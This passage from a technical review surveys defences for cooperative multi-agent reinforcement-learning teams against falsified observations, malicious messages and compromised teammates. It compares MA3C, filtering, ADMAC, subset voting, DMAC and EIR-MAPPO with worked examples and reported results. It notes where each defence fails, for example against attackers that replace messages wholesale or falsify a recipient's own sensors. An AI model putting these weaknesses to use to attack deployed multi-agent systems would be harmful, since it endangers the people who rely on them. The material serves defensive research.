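A defender could also monitor the victim's network for unusual activity. Gleave and colleagues found that adversarial opponents produced activity unlike that seen with the normal opponent used for comparison. But in the sumo contest between two-legged robots, other normal opponents produced activity as unusual as that produced by an opponent moving at random, so monitoring could raise a false alarm whenever the victim met an unfamiliar normal opponent.

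## Which defences help against false observations and messages?

Several defences keep trained teams working when an attacker falsifies part of what the agents receive, but each depends on some limit on the attacker. Developers can train the team under attack, teach agents to distrust suspicious messages or teammates, or have each agent choose its action by a vote among small groups of messages. Voting can provide guarantees about individual decisions, but it works badly when one agent knows something the others don't. All these methods protect agents while they act, whereas filtering shared parameters and using algorithms that can learn despite corrupted rewards protect training.

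### Training against one attacker or many

In adversarial training, the developer alternates between training an attacker to lower the reward of a frozen team and training the team against the frozen attacker. *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) applies this approach in RMA3C, which trains agents for up to 100,000 episodes against adversaries that alter the states the agents observe. The paper then uses the saved adversaries to train and test other methods. These tests do not show how a finished team would perform against a newly trained attacker.

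A team may learn to beat only the attackers it has trained against. Suppose a robot searching for a parcel has time to hear only one of two scouts. It earns a reward of 10 if it follows a true report, 0 if it follows a false one, and 6 if it ignores both scouts and searches alone. If the attacker always falsifies scout 1's reports, the robot learns to follow scout 2 and earns 10. If a new attacker falsifies scout 2's reports, the robot earns 0. Similarly, the runner that trained against one adversarial blocker lost to new ones.

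If each training game instead uses one of the two attackers at random, following either scout earns 5 on average. The robot therefore learns to search alone, which earns 6 against either attacker but also only 6 when nobody attacks. The two attackers must differ, because a second copy of the first would teach the robot nothing new.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Communication-robust multi-agent learning by adaptable auxiliary multi-agent adversary generation*, train teams against a varied population of attackers. Their method, MA3C, lets the attacker alter every message by a limited amount. With ten agents and five numbers per message, a single attacker would have to choose 450 numbers at every step. MA3C divides the work among ten cooperating attackers, one for each sender, so each chooses 45. One such group counts as one member of the population, which normally has 20 members. Training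 repeats these steps:

1. Pick a quarter of the population at random and train those members further against the current team.
2. Record how the team behaves under each newly trained member. A network condenses the recordings into a list of numbers, so that attacks with similar effects get similar lists.
3. If a new member's list is far from all the others, it replaces the oldest member. Otherwise, only the more harmful of the new member and its nearest neighbour stays.
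4. Train the team, drawing one member of the population at random for each game.

In one StarCraft task, the resulting attackers learned different tricks. One sent two fighters to a false enemy position, and another made one fighter wander off while its team-mate fought alone.

Yuan and colleagues report that MA3C was at least about as robust as the alternatives. A team trained only on random noise coped well with noise, but in a task where agents had to reach a goal simultaneously, newly trained attackers cut its success rate by 87 percentage points. Training against a single attacker and its earlier versions made teams perform worse when nobody attacked. In the one task where the researchers varied the size of the attacker population, training against five attackers worked about as well as training against 20, but a population that never trained beyond its random starting point worked poorly.

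MA3C maximises the team's average reward over a population of attackers, so the team can still do very badly against one of them. A policy that earns 10 against 19 attackers and 0 against the twentieth averages 9.5, so it scores higher on this objective than a policy that earns 9 against all 20. The team also trains only on changes up to a fixed size. Larger changes did more harm to every method tested, though MA3C still performed best in the StarCraft task.

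### Repairing suspicious messages

Xue and colleagues also developed a defence against their attack, in which a compromised team member learns to send harmful messages. The attacker's random messages did little damage before training, but the trained attacker lowered the reward of CommNet teams by 40% and 33% in two versions of a hunting game.

The defence is a filter between senders and recipients, with two networks:

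- A detector estimates the probability that each message is malicious and flags messages at random according to those probabilities.
- A reconstructor replaces each flagged message with its best guess at the original.

The filter trains in a simulator that reveals which messages the attacker altered and what they originally contained. The filter restored most of the hunting teams' reward. In a small traffic game, the attack lowered the success rate from 99.9% to 87.2%, and the filter raised it to 96.4%. In a large one, the rate fell from 94.9% to 88.8% and recovered to 93.2%, but the last two figures are uncertain by 7 to 8 points, so that recovery is unclear. Neither of the filter's two networks worked well without the other.

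When Xue and colleagues froze the filter and retrained the attacker, the hunting teams' reward fell again by about 30% and 20%. They therefore treat attack and defence as a zero-sum game in which each side can choose among several trained networks. Suppose the team's reward is:

| | Attacker 1 | Attacker 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Filter 1** | 10 | 4 |
| **Filter 2** | 3 | 9 |

Filter 1 alone guarantees only 4 and filter 2 only 3, but using each filter half the time earns 6.5 on average against either attacker. ℜ-MACRL calculates such an equilibrium, trains a new attacker against the mixture of filters and a new filter against the mixture of attackers, and adds both to the table. It repeats this until neither side finds a better attacker or filter, or time runs out.

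The mixture beat a single filter in every test, but only slightly. In the hunting and StarCraft tasks, its reward under attack was 2% to 11% higher, including in two tests where two of four agents were malicious. The guarantee covers only attackers like those in the table.

Reconstruction needs some trace of the original message. In these experiments, the attacker was penalised for large changes, so traces usually remained. If an attacker replaces a message completely, the reconstructor cannot reliably recover information that only the sender had.

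### Giving doubtful messages less weight

Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense*, have the recipient judge each message against what it has seen itself. If a message reports a target at a place the agent has already searched, the agent has reason to doubt it. Their method, ADMAC, doesn't delete doubtful messages or try to repair them. It reduces their influence on the decision:

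v = b(h) + Σ w(mⱼ) f(o, mⱼ)

Here v contains one preference score for each action, b(h) is the agent's own preference based on its memory h, and f(o, mⱼ) is what message mⱼ adds, given the observation o. The weight w(mⱼ) is between 0 and 1. The agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to e raised to that action's score.

Suppose robot 2 is at the crossing and receives three messages, of which the one from robot 1 is false:

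| | Go | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 2's own preference | 0 | 1 |
| Message from robot 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Message from robot 4 | 0 | 1 |
| False message from robot 1 | 5 | 0 |

If every message has a weight of 1, the totals are 5 for going and 3 for waiting, so robot 2 goes with a probability of 88%. If the false message has a weight of 0.1, the totals are 0.5 and 3, and the probability falls to 8%. Adding preferences in this way makes it easy to control each message's effect, whereas an ordinary network mixes the messages in ways that make it hard to reduce the effect of just one.

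The weights come from a classifier that learns from about 300,000 examples. Yu and colleagues first train the team without attacks. They then replace some messages with random content and alter others using the agents' gradients. They label a message reliable if it supports the action the agent would have chosen without tampering. A false message can therefore be labelled reliable, and a true one unreliable.

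Yu and colleagues tested ADMAC with five agents in three tasks: collecting food, reaching a fixed prey and finding treasure for one another. Messages were numbers between −1 and 1. The attacks were random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the most harmful of ten random messages, a one-step gradient attack with a change of 1 per number, and a five-step attack with changes of 0.3 per step. None was identical to the attacks used in training. For each setting, they trained five teams, ran 500 test games and measured how many steps the team took to finish.

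ADMAC had the best overall results. Adversarial training helped under strong attacks but made teams slightly slower when there was no attack. A version of ADMAC with a perfect classifier did better still, so most of the remaining harm came from misjudged messages. The attacks all chose each false message separately, so the tests do not cover an attacker that learns over many games which messages the classifier rates as reliable. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that ADMAC becomes less robust when messages carry unique information, because the recipient then has nothing to check them against. ADMAC currently requires a fixed list of actions.

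### Deciding from many small subsets

Sun and colleagues designed the ablated message ensemble (AME) to protect an agent without judging individual messages, even if an attacker replaces a minority of the messages it receives with any content. During training, without attacks, the agent learns to act on its own observations and a random subset of k messages. After training, it runs the same policy on every possible subset of k messages. It then takes the most common result if actions come from a list, or the median if they are quantities such as speed.

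Small subsets are more likely to be clean. With nine messages, two of them false, the numbers are:

| Messages per subset | Number of subsets | Subsets with no false message | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 7 | 78% |
| 2 | 36 | 21 | 58% |
| 3 | 84 | 35 | 42% |

When the agent's action is a quantity, the guarantee requires more than half of the subsets to contain no false messages, so the agent can use two messages at a time but not three. Against four false messages, it could use only one at a time, which would leave five of the nine subsets clean. Larger subsets give the agent more information for each decision, so Sun and colleagues use the largest size that meets the condition.

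When most subsets are clean, the median lies between the lowest and highest values that the clean subsets recommend. If the 21 clean subsets recommend speeds between 40 and 50 and the other 15 recommend 200, the median is between 40 and 50. But a value in this range isn't always safe. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on the left (−1) or the right (+1). Ten clean subsets recommend −1 and 11 recommend +1, and the attacker makes the other 15 recommend 0. The median is 0, so the robot drives straight into the obstacle. Sun and colleagues treat values within the range as relatively safe mainly when the clean recommendations are close together.

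When the agent chooses from a list of actions, the condition is that the winning action gets more votes than false messages can influence. Here they can influence at most 36 − 21 = 15 votes, so an action with at least 16 must have a vote from at least one clean subset. The agent can check this at every step if it knows the largest possible number of false messages. If the condition always holds, the agent's total reward is at least the worst that its policy could earn from random clean subsets. However, the winning action may not be the one with the most clean votes. If the clean votes split 10, 10 and 1, the attacker can add its 15 votes to the last action and make it win with 16.

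Training takes no more computation than usual, but each agent in a ten-agent team must run the policy 36 times per decision, and in a 40-agent team it would be 741 times. An agent can use a random sample of subsets instead, but then the guarantee holds only with a certain probability.

Sun and colleagues tested AME in a food-collecting game with nine agents and a stock-keeping game with ten. When AME used subsets of two messages, agents that received one or two false messages earned close to the reward they earned without an attack. Even with three false messages, which is more than the condition allows, agents using AME did better than agents with no defence or with adversarial training. Under strong attacks, some undefended and adversarially trained agents did worse than agents that never communicated. Developers should therefore compare any message defence with switching communication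 off.

### When the vote misses what one agent knows

AME relies on different messages leading to similar decisions. If only one of nine senders has seen the target, its message appears in 8 of the 36 pairs, so the other 28 votes don't use it. Yu and colleagues found that AME performed badly in their tasks even without an attack, and Yuan and colleagues found that it did very badly in a game where one agent has to tell the others where the gold is.

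Some of these comparisons were outside AME's guarantee, which requires that fewer than half of the messages an agent receives are false. In the gold game, each of the three agents receives two messages, so one false message is half of them. In the ADMAC tests, each of the five agents receives four messages, so AME can tolerate one false message. If an attacker alters each message with a probability of 0.3, two or more of the four are false in about 35% of cases. Yuan and colleagues also report that MA3C did better when only some of the agents were under attack, which is closer to the setting AME was designed for.

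AME did better in the tests in *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), though not as well as the method the paper introduces, DMAC. Ma, Wang and colleagues observed that trained teams often rely on a few links. In one case, 30% of the links carried nearly 70% of the messages. DMAC trains an adversary to cut the most important links while cutting as few as possible, then retrains the team under these cuts so that it learns to use other links.

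The table shows the percentage of tasks completed by teams using T2MAC, a method in which agents learn whom to talk to:

| Defence | StarCraft: no attack | StarCraft: learned attack | StarCraft: random messages | Traffic: no attack | Traffic: learned attack | Traffic: random messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2 | 27.8 | 32.1 | 91.7 | 45.8 | 43.6 |
| AME | 82.2 | 37.6 | 39.3 | 91.9 | 50.8 | 53.5 |
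| ℜ-MACRL | 80.9 | 33.2 | 36.7 | 90.8 | 47.4 | 49.1 |
| DMAC | 83.7 | 60.4 | 69.9 | 93.8 | 70.4 | 73.8 |

DMAC trains only with missing messages, but here it also helps against false ones, probably because the team depends less on any single link. It comes with no guarantee, and its own developers ran the comparison. Ma and colleagues describe the learned attack as learning the strongest harmful messages, but random messages did slightly more damage to the undefended traffic team. A better attacker might reduce DMAC's advantage.

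### Working out which teammate is compromised

An attacker may control a teammate's actions instead of its messages. In *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) train teams for this case. They treat it as a Bayesian game, in which players don't know each other's types and act on how probable each type is. Here an agent's type is either cooperative or compromised, and at most one agent is compromised in each game. A compromised agent may take any action.

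Suppose robot 2 initially gives its partner a 10% chance of being compromised. An honest partner crosses out of turn 10% of the time, and a compromised one 80%. After the partner does it once, Bayes' rule raises the probability to

0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 47%

After a second bad crossing, the probability that the partner is compromised is 88%. Suppose also that close cooperation earns 10 with an honest partner and −10 with a compromised one, while caution earns 4 with either. At the start, the expected reward from cooperation is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, so robot 2 cooperates. After one bad crossing it falls to about 0.6, so robot 2 becomes cautious.

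Li and colleagues contrast this with earlier methods that seek the policy with the best average result over all possible traitors, using only the initial probabilities. In the example, such a policy would keep cooperating because 8 is more than 4. They prove that under worst-case attack, a policy that updates its beliefs eventually does at least as well as one that doesn't. The proof relies on the beliefs becoming correct given enough time. But a compromised agent might behave normally until the decisive moment, and a short game may then end before the others have any evidence.

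Agents can't apply Bayes' rule exactly because they don't know their teammates' policies, so Li and colleagues train a network to estimate which agents are compromised. The network takes an agent's history as input and learns from correct labels supplied by the simulator. The method, EIR-MAPPO, trains the attacker on a faster timescale than the team, so that the team always faces an attacker that has nearly finished adapting. Under certain assumptions, training converges with probability 1 to the intended equilibrium.

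The experiments tested EIR-MAPPO in a small matrix game, a food-gathering task and a StarCraft battle of four against three. A skilled StarCraft team could still win after losing one fighter to the attacker, since that left three against three. This was not the case in some earlier StarCraft experiments. Under attack, EIR-MAPPO came close to the highest possible reward in all three environments and did as well as a version that was told which agent was compromised. Without an attack, it performed about as well as ordinary training. Over a range of attacks, its average reward exceeded that of the other methods by about 6% in the first two environments and 25% in StarCraft. In one battle, the attacker's fighter walked away and two teammates on a less robust team followed it, while the EIR-MAPPO team kept fighting together.

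Li and colleagues also report that EIR-MAPPO withstood false observations that were absent from its training. They argue that false observations do harm only by changing actions, so a team prepared for bad actions is also prepared for false observations. This is plausible when the attacker deceives one agent and the others must cope with its behaviour. However, this preparation does not help the deceived agent itself, and if every agent's observations are false, no reliable teammates remain.

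### Does robustness carry over from one disturbance to another?

*Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, casts doubt on that argument. It reports 82,620 experiments, covering every combination of 18 tasks, 34 training configurations, 5 random seeds and 27 tests, which took about 230,000 GPU hours. The tasks simulate robotic hands, groups of drones, traffic lights and power grids.

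One test measured normal performance. The others used 13 kinds of disturbance: six to observations, six to actions and one to the environment, such as a change in mass or speed. For each kind, Li and colleagues measured how well the team performed during the disturbance (robustness) and how well it recovered from the state the disturbance left it in (resilience). The observation and action disturbances affected either all agents slightly or one agent more strongly.

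Teams that performed well under normal conditions also tended to cope well with mild disturbances, but this relationship weakened as disturbances became more severe. Robustness did not reliably carry over from one type of disturbance to another, or from changes affecting one agent to changes affecting all of them. Li and colleagues name EIR-MAPPO as a method that resists false actions but remains vulnerable to false observations, contrary to the 2023 conclusion.

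The study calls these types of disturbance uncorrelated, but its statistical test shows only that correlations between types are lower than correlations within a type, not that they are zero. Most of the teams had trained without any disturbance, so the results mainly show that a team that happens to resist one disturbance may not resist another. They are weaker evidence of how a defence trained on one disturbance would perform against another. The study did not include attacks on messages.

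In 9 of the 18 tasks, ordinary training choices had a stronger effect than the choice of learning algorithm. Teams usually did better when the network that estimates values learned faster than the policy, and when the networks used Leaky ReLU units, which still pass on a weak signal when their input is negative. Having all agents share one network often hurt performance, but it helped when the agents had similar jobs. Two standard techniques, GAE (which smooths estimates of how good an action was) and PopArt (which rescales the values a network learns), made results worse on average in these tasks.

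With the best settings for each task, normal performance rose by 53%, robustness by 35% and resilience by 60% on average. The same settings also improved the robustness of ERNIE, an existing method for training robust teams, by 66%. These gains are probably somewhat too high because Li and colleagues chose the settings using the same kinds of score that they report. Early stopping, which they also recommend, has a similar advantage because it keeps the version of the team with the best combined score during training. Even so, the results suggest that a new defence can look better than it is if its developers compare it with a badly tuned team.

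### Choosing among the defences

The defences assume such different attackers that no single ranking makes sense:

| Defence | Attacker it is designed for | Performance without an attack | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MA3C | Alters every message by a limited amount | Better preserved than with a single attacker, which lowered it in several tasks | Repeated training of up to 20 attackers, nothing extra in use |
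| ℜ-MACRL | Controls team members and alters their messages | Between 2.5 points lower and 1 point higher in Ma and colleagues' tests | Training of several attackers and filters, then one filter in use |
| ADMAC | Alters each message with some probability | No clear loss, and a gain in one task | About 300,000 labelled examples, then one small network run per message |
| AME | Replaces fewer than half of the messages with anything | Up to 2.1 points higher in Ma and colleagues' tests, but poor in Yu and colleagues' | Ordinary training, then 36 policy runs per decision for ten agents |
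| DMAC | Cuts important links in training, sends false messages in tests | 2.1 to 5.7 points higher | Training of an adversary and retraining of the team, nothing extra in use |
| EIR-MAPPO | Controls one teammate's actions | About the same | An attacker trained alongside the team, then a belief network in use |

AME offers the clearest protection for a large team whose messages contain overlapping information, provided that the developer can limit how many messages an attacker could reach. It gives little protection to a team of three. ADMAC suits agents that can check messages against their own experience. Neither method suits a scout whose report no other agent can confirm. In that case, protecting the scout and its communication link is likely to help more than any rule for combining messages.

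ADMAC and AME also assume that the recipient's own observations are true. An attacker who falsifies them can make ADMAC rate honest messages as unreliable. AME combines the recipient's observations with every subset of messages, so one false sensor reading affects all 36 votes, however few of the messages are false.
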